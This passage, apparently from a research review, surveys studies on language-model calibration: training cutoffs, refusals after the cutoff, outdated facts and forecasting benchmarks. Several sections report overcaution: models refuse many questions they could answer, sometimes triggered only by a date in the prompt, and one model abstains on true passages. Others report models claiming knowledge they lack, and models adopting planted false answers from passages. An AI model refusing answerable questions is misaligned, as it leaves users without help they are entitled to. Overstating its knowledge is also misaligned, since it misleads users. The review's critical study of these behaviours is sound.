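Popularity, measured by the number of documents shared by the question's subject and the answer, helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this count raised average AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 and lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.123. At a given level of confidence, right answers generally had higher counts than wrong ones, so adding the count reduced the grouping loss.

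The document count helped least where the facts were rarest. Ni and colleagues used confidence to judge each answer right or wrong and measured how often the judgment was correct. Using the document count raised the share of correct judgments from 81.9% to 89.5% on films and from 80.7% to 88.4% on songs, but only from 68.7% to 69.9% on basketball players. When most counts are close to zero, they do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

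Adding popularity did not help the correction carry over to new kinds of question either. On sets with their original mix of right and wrong answers, the network's ECE was 0.031 without popularity and 0.041 with it. When the network was fitted on one set and tested on another, such as films and then songs, the figures were 0.137 and 0.147. AUROC still improved slightly, from 0.828 to 0.845, so the document count still helped somewhat to rank answers, though it did not keep confidence levels accurate on unfamiliar questions.

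These results also don't establish that popularity causes the overconfidence. Ni and colleagues had no access to any model's training data and used Wikipedia and Wikidata as stand-ins for how often a model had seen a name, and they point out that their evidence is correlational. A subject with many Wikipedia pages may differ in other ways, such as having a shorter or more distinctive name. Researchers could settle the question by training otherwise identical models on text in which chosen facts appear more or less often, then comparing the models' confidence.

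The method also needs a popularity count, so it suits questions about named people, films and places. Ni and colleagues set the count to zero when they could not find an entity in Wikidata or Wikipedia, so an obscure village missing from both gets the same count as a name the model has invented. Asking the model to estimate popularity avoids the need for outside data, but it raised the share of correct verdicts only from 77.1% to 79.0%. A count taken from last year's Wikipedia also understates the popularity of someone who became famous last week.

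## Events and changes after the training data ends

Someone who became famous last week is missing from a model's training data, not just rare in it. Unless the model can search the web, it should usually abstain when asked about them. There are exceptions. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) mentions a question about which of two named players won a tennis semi-final in September 2025. A model that has never heard of the match has a 50% chance of guessing right, so it would be calibrated if it picked a player with 50% confidence.

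A model can fail on a question about recent events for three reasons. The event may have happened after the model's training data ends. The model may have learned an answer that was once correct but is now out of date, such as the name of a football team's coach. Or it may be wrong about when its training data ends, and so refuse questions it could answer or answer questions the data doesn't cover.

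### Estimating a cutoff from the answers

Developers often state a model's training cutoff. Researchers can also estimate it by asking the model about dated events and looking for the date at which its accuracy falls.

Pęzik and colleagues built a quiz for this purpose from a sample of about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from the items, and the researchers selected 1,713 by hand. They discarded questions that a model could answer without having seen the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The model that drafted the questions also graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 by how well it matched the reference answer. An algorithm then searched the scores in date order for changepoints, which are dates where the average score shifts abruptly. It adds a changepoint only if doing so improves the fit by more than a set penalty, so a few lucky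 guesses after the cutoff don't produce one.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation and share prices. The model has to pick one of three or four possible values, so refusals can't mask its knowledge. The cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy stays above a threshold, set halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on 2015–2020. If a model got 75% right for those years and chance is 27%, the threshold is 51%.

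The table gives some of Pęzik and colleagues' results. The last column is the share of questions each model refused after its last changepoint.

| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Changepoints | Refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | 96% |
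| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS 120B gave a date two years before its accuracy fell, and Grok 4 gave one about a year too early.

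The declared cutoff is often later than the date the model's knowledge reaches, because it marks when the developer stopped collecting text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) call the earlier date the effective cutoff, and find that it differs between sources within the same training data. One reason it is earlier is that text scraped from the web contains many old copies of pages. Another, as with Kalai and Vempala's rare facts, is that few people had written about the last few months before the declared cutoff when the text was collected.

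The estimated cutoff also depends on the questions used to measure it. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy held up until 2023 on Pęzik and colleagues' news quiz, but on Qian and colleagues' economic figures it fell to chance after the middle of 2021, ten quarters before the declared cutoff. For this reason, *HindsightBench* (2026), which audits how models handle dated economic decisions, measures the cutoff on the same task it audits.

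Scores may also fall because the model refuses to answer rather than because it lacks the knowledge, if the developer trained it to decline questions about anything after its declared cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its stated cutoff, and warns that a model's actual knowledge may extend a few months past such a date.

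Some changepoints probably come from the quiz rather than the models' training. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two changepoints in one model may correspond to different stages of its training. But at least eleven of their models, from nine companies, have a changepoint dated 19 or 26 February 2023. It's unlikely that nine companies changed their data collection in the same fortnight, so the questions after that date may be harder. For models with two changepoints, the later one is the better estimate of when the training data ends.

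### Guessing and refusing after the cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues instructed models in the quiz prompt not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. Refusal rates after the last changepoint still ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that smaller models refuse less, which is true within the Gemma and GPT-OSS families. But GPT-4o mini refused 96% of questions and Ministral 8B refused 92%, so a small model can evidently learn to refuse.

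Models that kept answering were mostly wrong. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.19 out of 2 after its changepoint and refused 32% of the questions. If refusals scored zero, it earned about 14% of the available points on the questions it attempted, and Gemma 3 4B earned about 8%.

Further training can change this behaviour considerably, as one pair of models shows. PLLuM 24B is Mistral Small 3.2 with further training on new text. Of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, it got 20 fully right (7.9%), 27 partly right (10.7%) and 205 wrong (81.4%). The original Mistral Small refused nearly all the questions about 2025 and got all 15 that it attempted wrong. Pęzik and colleagues attribute PLLuM's 20 fully correct answers to guessing and grading errors.

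A benchmark that counts only right answers would rank PLLuM above Mistral Small, 20 to 0. Under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence target of 50%, each wrong answer would lose one point, so PLLuM would score −185 and Mistral Small −15. These scores give partly right answers no points and assume that PLLuM's zeros were wrong answers rather than refusals. On the same assumption, a user who disputed PLLuM's answers at random would be right at least 81% of the time.

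Mistral Small got all 15 of the questions it attempted wrong, but 15 is too few to show much about its accuracy. A model that is right 18% of the time would still get all 15 wrong about one time in 20.

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested nine models on a larger quiz of 23,446 question-answer pairs about notable events from 2015 to April 2025, both global and in 22 individual countries. They took the events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries and used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write the questions and grade the answers. Its grades matched a human's on 88.5% of a sample of 200. Accuracy was fairly stable across 2015–2017, 2018–2020 and 2021–2022, then fell sharply for 2023–2025, when the models' training data ended. Most models also refused many more questions about that last period, although the prompt contained no instruction about refusing.

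A benchmark score can depend heavily on a model's training cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a cutoff of July 2024, beat its GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023, by 14 points on all events but by only 2 points on events before 2023. About 41% of the questions concern 2023–2025, so if these figures are averages over questions, the lead on those must have been about 30 points.

Models can also lack knowledge of older events. Nine of the 22 countries trailed the United States by 20 points or more even on events before 2023. Thin coverage of Congolese news in general may therefore limit what a model knows more than its cutoff date does, and a model that relies on the date to decide when to refuse will not account for these gaps.

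### Answers that have changed

A question whose answer has changed since training may contain no unfamiliar date or name, unlike a question about last month's storm. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in factory workers required action. That level became the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's declared cutoff of December 2023. The model cited older, less protective American standards and expressed no uncertainty.

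Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, measured how such changes affect calibration. They tested two systems on 322 questions from real searches and graded them against the correct answers of 2018 and then those of 2021. Nearly half the correct answers had changed. One system, T5, answered from memory, and the other, DPR, looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A separate model, trained on 2018 answers, estimated confidence in the systems' answers. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4% for T5 and from 37.9% to 17.1% for DPR.

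| ECE | 2018 answers | 2021 answers | 2021 answers, zero confidence where the answer had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DPR | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The questions and the confidence were the same in the first two columns, so the rise in ECE came entirely from changed answers. This change is the second term in the earlier formula for splitting a shift, and reweighting can't correct it. Calculating the last column requires knowing which answers have changed, and a deployed system doesn't have that information.

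Zhang and Choi's substitute was to predict how long each fact usually stays true and reduce the confidence accordingly:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c \times P(d \ge m)$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence, $d$ is how long the fact lasts and $m$ is the time since training. If a model is 90% confident who coaches a team, and such posts last three years or more 40% of the time, its confidence after three years should be 36%. This lowered ECE to 0.13 for T5 and 0.24 for DPR. Much of that improvement came from lowering confidence overall. When Zhang and Choi spread the same total reduction equally across all answers, ECE was 0.18 and 0.26. These systems predate today's chatbots, but the duration method needs only a date, so it could work with any model.

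Current confidence measures don't seem to detect changed answers on their own. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They tested whether signals from the models could distinguish facts that had changed since training from facts that hadn't. Signals based on the model's uncertainty or on signs of correctness had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance, so the models were about as confident in outdated answers as in current ones.

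A probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained specifically on changed facts did much better, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95. It can't have detected the changes themselves, because they happened after the model's training data ended. Presumably it picks up signs that a fact is due to change or that the question concerns a period the training data barely covers. The probe wasn't simply relying on the year in the question, since Elbadry and colleagues tested it only on years after each cutoff.

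### Refusing questions the model could answer

A model that refuses every question about recent years avoids wrong answers but also withholds right ones. Zhang and Choi gave their 322 questions to an early GPT-4, which declined 95% of those whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021 and 79% of those whose answers hadn't. It may not have known some of the unchanged answers either, but a refusal was almost no evidence that an answer had changed. About 53% of the questions it declined had changed answers, compared with 49% of all the questions. A response was stronger evidence that the answer hadn't changed, since only about 8 of the 43 questions it answered had changed answers.

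That was in 2023, but later models also refuse too much. In Almeida and colleagues' test, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 declined unusually many questions about events before its own cutoff, which lowered its overall accuracy.

Models sometimes refuse to answer because of a date in the prompt, largely regardless of what they know. The standard prompt format for Meta's Llama models gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 on the line above the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that changing the current date to 25 February 1941 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU by 18.8 points. The drop was 5.2 points when answers were scored by the probability the model gave each answer letter, so most of the original loss came from refusals. Four other model families whose prompts also include a cutoff showed no significant loss of this kind.

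Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 784 questions:

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 246 | 147 |

When the model attempted an answer, it was right on 28% of questions about the period after its training cutoff and 33% of obscure questions about the period before it. Although its accuracy was similarly low on both, it refused 30% of the post-cutoff questions and none of the obscure ones. Kazei concludes that the cutoff, not the model's own uncertainty, triggers refusals. The design somewhat favours this conclusion, because nearly every post-cutoff question names a year and Kazei wrote most of them to elicit refusals.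 The model also graded its own answers, and a second grader with web access was stricter.

### What newer models do

GPT-5 recognises where its knowledge ends, but it also says it is guessing on many earlier facts that it can answer correctly. Qian and colleagues asked models for a value alone, and also for a value with a statement that they knew it or were guessing. The table uses 1,340 facts, of which 333 are Federal Reserve decisions on interest rates and 1,007 are figures that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's. Chance accuracy is about 27%.

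| Model | Right when it said it knew | Right when it said it didn't | Said it didn't know: before cutoff | Said it didn't know: after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 61% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 34% | 60% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 29% | 22% | 78% |

Qian and colleagues estimated the models' knowledge cutoffs from their accuracy. GPT-5 claimed knowledge of events up to its estimated cutoff, the third quarter of 2024, and none after that. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge of events for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

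On facts from before its cutoff, GPT-5 erred the other way, getting 76% right but claiming to know only about 45%, by the table's figures. Qian and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, since it correctly answered questions on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. That is a little harsh, because knowing a share price means knowing it to the cent, while a fair idea of the price is enough to pick the closest of four values. Consistent with this, the gap was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time and claimed knowledge 5% of the time.

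When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a prediction and told it to assume a date just before the event, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models used fewer later facts when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that date was today. They argue that models have no stable notion of a cutoff.

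### What refusals reveal about confidence

Most of these studies record answers and refusals but not numerical confidence. If a model answers only when its confidence is at least $t$, and a share $a$ of its answers is right, its overconfidence gap on those answers is at least $t - a$. If PLLuM treated "don't speculate" as an instruction to answer only when at least 50% confident, its gap on the 252 questions was at least 42 points.

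A high refusal rate on questions about recent events doesn't show that a model is well calibrated on them, because refusals may not come from low confidence. Nobody knows what confidence threshold PLLuM used, if any, and the results for Llama and Qwen3 suggest that a date can trigger a refusal by itself. A model may have learned to decline questions that mention a recent year, in which case it would still be confident about a changed fact or a recent event when the question gives no date.

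Few studies measure confidence on recent events, apart from forecasting tests such as Nel's. Kazei found that token probabilities averaged about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. Refusals also scored high, because their token probabilities reflect how predictable the wording of the refusal is, not how likely the model was to answer correctly.

Stated confidence has had less testing. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model about 20 events, including whether each fell after its cutoff, and had it rate its confidence from 1 to 5. It gave 1 to the eight events it judged too recent, among them the 2024 Paris Olympics, and 4 to the other twelve. Lower confidence on recent events is appropriate, but the model used only two of the five ratings, and the researchers asked about the cutoff directly,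 which users don't. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes claims whose truth changes over time, so its calibration figures don't apply to them.

Retraining a model on recent text moves the cutoff, but confidence may not keep up with what the model has learned. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, compared successive versions of open models during their training. They measured confidence by how much probability a model gave to its answer across several candidates. For one 8-billion-parameter model on quiz questions, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions, but only 0.760 on questions that one version got right and another got wrong. The model's confidence therefore partly reflects which questions are hard rather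 than what the model knows, and that part doesn't change when the model learns something new.

### When someone else supplies the answer

Users who dispute an answer about a recent event usually offer another one, and the model has little knowledge to check it against. *FutureBench* (2026) tested models on events after their cutoffs, where they were right 1.3% to 10.0% of the time without any passages to consult. The researchers then gave them passages containing either the true answer or a planted false one, and a prompt that asked them to check the passage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still adopted more than 91% of the planted answers. Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick adopted fewer than they had without the request to check, but mostly because they abstained. Of 247 responses in which Claude 3.7 stopped adopting the false answer, 243 became abstentions and 4 became correct.

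When the passage was true, checking lowered Claude 3.7's accuracy from 71.6% to 56.0% and turned 290 correct answers into abstentions. Models may well treat a user's objection differently from a passage. But a user who correctly reports last week's election result is also giving the model true information, which Claude 3.7's extra caution made it less likely to accept.

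## Forecasts scored once the outcome is known

Forecasting tests ask a model how likely an event is, such as a team winning on Sunday, whereas quizzes about recent events mostly don't ask for a probability. Researchers score the answer once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. The model can't have memorised the result if nobody knew it when its training data ended. Most of these tests take their questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Because traders have money at stake, each question comes with precise rules for settling it, and the price of a contract can be read as the crowd's probability.

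### Keeping the outcome out of reach

The safest method is to ask for forecasts before the event. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) does this with Prophet Arena, a benchmark that adds 20 unresolved Kalshi events a day and collects forecasts at scheduled times before each one resolves. Because waiting for outcomes is slow, most studies instead ask about past events that came after the model's training cutoff, which means the outcome can leak into the test.

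A model's training data may contain the outcome of a question labelled "post-cutoff". In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li and colleagues at Brown University count a question as post-cutoff if it resolved on or after 30 June 2025. That date suits Claude Opus 4.1, whose cutoff they put at March 2025, but they list cutoffs after that date for the other three Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff of January 2026, so 488 of the 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved before its training data ended.

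A search tool may also find the outcome, which could make a poor forecaster look like a good one. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the month in which a scientific result would appear. The right month scored 1, and other answers scored less the further off they were. On results published after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.24 without search, 0.31 when it could search only material from before the cutoff, and 0.75 with unrestricted search.

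Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, checked for this kind of leak. The models received news summaries with questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Lu collected the news for 334 questions afterwards and filtered it by date, and collected the news for another 130 on the day the question opened. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 (standard error 0.010) on the first set and 0.138 (standard error 0.016) on the second. Collecting the news late apparently didn't help o3 much, although the two sets had different questions and the standard errors are too large to rule out a small leak.

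Even the choice of questions can carry information about the outcome. Suppose a researcher in November collects every question that resolved in October. "Will the minister resign by the end of the year?" will be among them only if the minister has resigned, because the question can't resolve "no" before the year ends. A calibrated forecaster who gave each such question a 20% chance would look badly underconfident, since every one in the sample resolved "yes". Nel's 300 Kalshi questions closed within 46 days of each other, so they could have this problem, and the paper reports no check for it.

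### The question and nothing else

Li and colleagues drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket records, on subjects from cryptocurrency to the weather. About half had resolved by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. Six models each gave a probability from the question alone, without news, market prices or search. The last row of the table shows the score for giving every question in a period the same probability, the share of that period's questions that resolved "yes".

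| Model | Brier score, resolved by end of 2024 | Brier score, resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Constant forecast | 0.233 | 0.216 |

On the later questions, the four Claude models beat the constant forecast by 0.024 to 0.033, which is more than chance would produce but removes only 11% to 15% of its error. Qwen 32B was about level with it, and Qwen 7B was worse. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. (Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 2,294 of the 3,000 questions, so its scores come from a different sample.)

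All six raw scores improved after the cutoff, mostly because the later outcomes were more one-sided, which also helped the constant forecast. Opus 4.1's lead over that forecast grew from 0.022 on the earlier questions to 0.033 on the later ones, while Sonnet 4.5's shrank from 0.037 to 0.030. Li and colleagues also varied the gap they left after the cutoff from 0 to 360 days, and the post-cutoff score stayed between 0.180 and 0.195.

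This seems to conflict with the quizzes on recent events, where accuracy fell sharply. The models probably remembered few outcomes of the earlier markets, so they had little advantage to lose on the later ones. If Opus had remembered how the earlier markets resolved, its score on them would have been close to zero instead of 0.21. More than a third of the later questions concern cryptocurrency, weather or sport, and such results rarely appear in text often enough for a model to learn them.

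Calibration may even have improved, though the difference may be noise. In their appendix, Li and colleagues break down the Brier score of one Opus model, whose version they don't specify. Its reliability term, the squared calibration error, fell from 0.023 on the earlier questions to 0.012 on the later ones, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The square roots of these figures put the typical gap between probability and frequency at about 15 percentage points on the earlier questions and 11 on the later ones. Resolution, which measures how well the probabilities separate likely events from unlikely ones, also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034. The model's forecasts were therefore less informative about the later events, but they matched the outcomes at least as well. With perfect calibration, the model would have scored 0.181 on the later questions instead of 0.193, so most of its error came from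 uncertainty about the outcomes.

Li and colleagues also report that Claude models did better on prominent questions than on less prominent ones before the cutoff, but worse after it, with prominence measured by trading volume. Each model's Brier score on the most traded third of questions was 0.005 to 0.026 lower (better) than on the least traded third before the cutoff, and 0.005 to 0.019 higher after it. This is what one would expect if models remember famous results but have no memory of new ones.

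However, the evidence for this is thin. Each third has only about 500 questions, so chance could move such a gap by 0.01 or more. The four models' results aren't independent either, because they answered the same questions and made similar errors. Heavily traded questions may also be closer contests, and Li and colleagues don't report how a constant forecast would score on each third, which would show whether they are. Their conclusion that a question's subject matters more than the choice of model has the same problem. Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport, but if only 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", a constant forecast of 15% would score about 0.13 on them.

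Nel gave five models slightly more information, the question and the rules for resolving it, and reported that all five were systematically overconfident. Their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy by as much as 16 points, the gap for Qwen3-235B. When the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. Their confidence also did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2 averaged about 82% confidence on its right answers and 77% on its wrong ones, so its confidence would have been little help to a user disputing a forecast.

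The published calibration errors probably overstate the problem. Three other models seem to have misread the prompt in the same way as GPT-5.2. The four models' reported Brier scores are 0.34 to 0.43, far worse than the 0.24 of a constant forecast. If each number is instead scored as the model's confidence in the answer it gave, the averages in the paper imply scores of roughly 0.22 to 0.25, about level with the constant forecast. The models were still overconfident.

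Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.120 is more trustworthy. But the sample of 300 questions leaves only 16 to 42 in each of the ten bins, which inflates ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same spread of probabilities would show an ECE of about 0.06. Li and colleagues' Opus model had a typical error of 11 points on a much larger sample. For Claude at least, the two studies' results are fairly similar, and the larger errors in Nel's study come from models that Li and colleagues didn't test.

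### Adding news and prices

Prophet Arena gives every model much more information. A search agent collects recent news about each event, and the models see summaries of that news together with current Kalshi prices. Yang and colleagues analysed 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them in sport. Each event can include many yes-or-no markets, such as one for every team that might win a championship. The table shows the five models they highlight out of 23, with the market prices as a baseline.

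| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 0.043 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.041 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.060 | 0.219 |
| Market prices | 0.069 | 0.187 |

All five models were better calibrated than the market, though Gemini only barely. Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, and its lead of 0.003 was within the margin of error. A simple strategy of betting one dollar on each market still lost money with every model's forecasts, returning an average of 94 cents with GPT-5's and less with the others.

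Easy questions may explain part of the low ECE. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 markets, about 53 per event. If 30 teams can win a championship, 29 markets resolve "no", and a model that gives most of those a probability near zero will be well calibrated on them. Yang and colleagues note that extreme probabilities were common and that o3, the best-calibrated model, was almost always right when it used them.

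Market prices matter even more. In an experiment on 100 events, Yang and colleagues gave models news, prices, both or neither. Average Brier scores were worst with neither and best with both, but prices alone did nearly as well as both. A model that copies the price is as well calibrated as the market, regardless of its own knowledge. Some models did better than the price long before the event. Close to the event, traders reacted to news faster than the models, so Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours.

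Models given news without prices were still overconfident. Lu gave 12 models up to 30 news summaries per question and took the median of five forecasts from each. According to the calibration plots, most were well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance but overconfident about likely ones. GPT-4.1's forecasts matched how often events happened up to about 70%, but above that, events happened much less often than it predicted. Some events that Qwen3-32B rated as nearly certain happened only half the time.

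Lu also compares expert forecasters with the models, but the samples are too small and too different to show which did better. Lu concludes that the experts did far better, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.135 for o3. The experts' figure is their median over questions, equal to the score for a single 85% forecast that comes true, while o3's is evidently a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, slightly worse than o3's on all 334. Of the 130 questions with news from the opening day, the experts answered 41 and averaged 0.122, while o3-pro averaged 0.131 on all 130.

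ForecastBench, a benchmark by Ezra Karger and colleagues that keeps adding new questions, compares models with people more directly. In its 2025 paper, expert forecasters beat the best models, as Li and colleagues and Nel both note. But according to Lu, the newest model in that paper was Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which scored 0.181 on Lu's questions. We can therefore infer little about o3 from the experts' lead, and even less about the models of 2026.

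### Calibration on both sides of the cutoff

To isolate the cutoff, researchers need to ask the same kinds of question about events before and after it. Wu and colleagues did so with scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned each paper's abstract into several questions:

- whether a stated result would appear by a given date (the answer is always "yes")
- the same question with a detail altered so that the paper no longer supports it (always "no")
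- which of four methods would produce the result
- in which month the result would appear.

The full collection has 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances. A supplementary table gives the calibration of three models on a sample of 500, before and after each model's own cutoff. The ECEs below are for the models without search.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
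| Will it happen? (true claims) | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.215 → 0.221 | 0.401 → 0.448 |
| Will it happen? (altered claims) | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.497 → 0.564 | 0.187 → 0.193 |
| Which method? | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.252 → 0.332 | 0.074 → 0.040 |
| Which month? | 0.321 → 0.339 | 0.497 → 0.278 | 0.311 → 0.251 |

(The caption names only two search settings for three values per cell, so the order here follows the table before it in the supplement.)

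ECE rose in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four, with changes between −0.22 and +0.08. ECE varied much more with the kind of question than with the cutoff. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of about 0.04 when choosing between methods and more than 0.3 when naming a month, both before and after its cutoff.

The first two rows are best read together, because the correct answer is the same for every claim in a row. A model that leans towards "no" will look badly calibrated on true claims and better on altered ones. After its cutoff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was overconfident by 45 points on true claims and underconfident by 12 on altered ones. Averaging the two rows equally, as Wu and colleagues do for accuracy, gives an overconfidence gap of about 14 points for GPT-5.4, 16 for Claude and 9 for DeepSeek after their cutoffs, compared with about 20, 23 and 9 before. The models were overconfident about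 whether advances would happen, but no more so for advances after their cutoffs than for earlier ones.

This doesn't mean that the models forecast well. On questions from after their cutoffs, all six models in the main study predicted whether a result would appear with close to the 50% accuracy expected by chance. In a separate comparison, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o answered 73% of such questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, the questions all concerned AI, and the participants answered after many of the results had come out. Wu and colleagues told them to skip any questions they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

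With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) on claims from after its cutoff fell from 0.152 to 0.039 when the claims were true, but rose from 0.211 to 0.527 when they had been altered. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a question about metal catalysts was altered to add a limit on particle size that was not in the paper. GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered "yes". The same problem may occur when a user disputes a detail of an answer, because a source that matches the general topic can make the model more confident in the wrong detail.

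### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in what they give the models, what they ask and what they compare the results with.

| Study | Information given | Questions | Baseline | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Question only | 3,000 from Polymarket, mixed subjects | Constant forecast | Typical error of about 11 points for one Opus model after the cutoff |
| Nel | Question and resolution rules | 300 from Kalshi, 28% sport | Constant forecast | Overconfident by 4.5 to 16 points |
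| Yang and colleagues | News and market prices | 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% sport | Market prices | ECE of 0.041 to 0.067 for five models |
| Lu | News | 464 from Metaculus, many on politics and economics | Expert forecasters | Overconfident about likely events |
| Wu and colleagues | Question, with or without search | 500 scientific advances | Chance | ECE of 0.04 to 0.56 without search after the cutoff |

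The information given to the model seems to best explain why results differ between studies. The only study that supplied market prices had the lowest calibration errors on general events, and its own experiment shows that prices account for much of the improvement in Brier score. People who ask a chatbot about a recent event rarely supply a market price, so the question-only studies better reflect their situation.

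Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after rebalancing their sample across subjects, so the large share of sport questions doesn't explain their results by itself. Question format has a larger effect. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right about half the time, so even if it is completely certain, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by only about 50 percentage points. On questions such as the birthplace of a little-known basketball player, where almost every guess is wrong, the gap can approach 100 points. Forecasting tests with two outcomes therefore can't show the worst overconfidence a user might meet.

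Whether a score counts as a success can also depend on the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.186 on Polymarket questions with no information and beat its baseline, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.194 on Kalshi events with news and prices and did worse than its baseline. The questions were different, so this doesn't show that the information made forecasts worse. A constant forecast is an easy baseline to beat. It tests whether a model knows anything about individual events, while a market price tests whether it knows anything that traders don't.

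### Hedging about the future

A model may hedge when asked "Will this candidate win?" because the word "will" signals that the outcome is uncertain. "Who won?" gives no such signal, so the model may answer as confidently as if it knew, even when the election took place after its training cutoff. If so, forecasting tests understate how overconfident models are about recent events in ordinary conversation. This is an inference, and the evidence for it is mixed.

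Some results suggest that models hedge about the future. Yang and colleagues compared models' probabilities with market prices for events that later happened, and most models were more cautious than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability close to 100% even when traders were almost certain. Li and colleagues found that the errors of the four Claude models were more alike on new events than on old ones, with an average correlation of 0.75 against 0.53. They suggest that the models were all hedging towards the same base rate, but models that share training data could also make similar mistakes without hedging.

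Nel's results are evidence against the idea that language models generally hedge. Nel asked questions that were plainly about the future and prompted the models to be calibrated, but GPT-5.2 still gave at least 90% confidence to 104 of its 300 forecasts.

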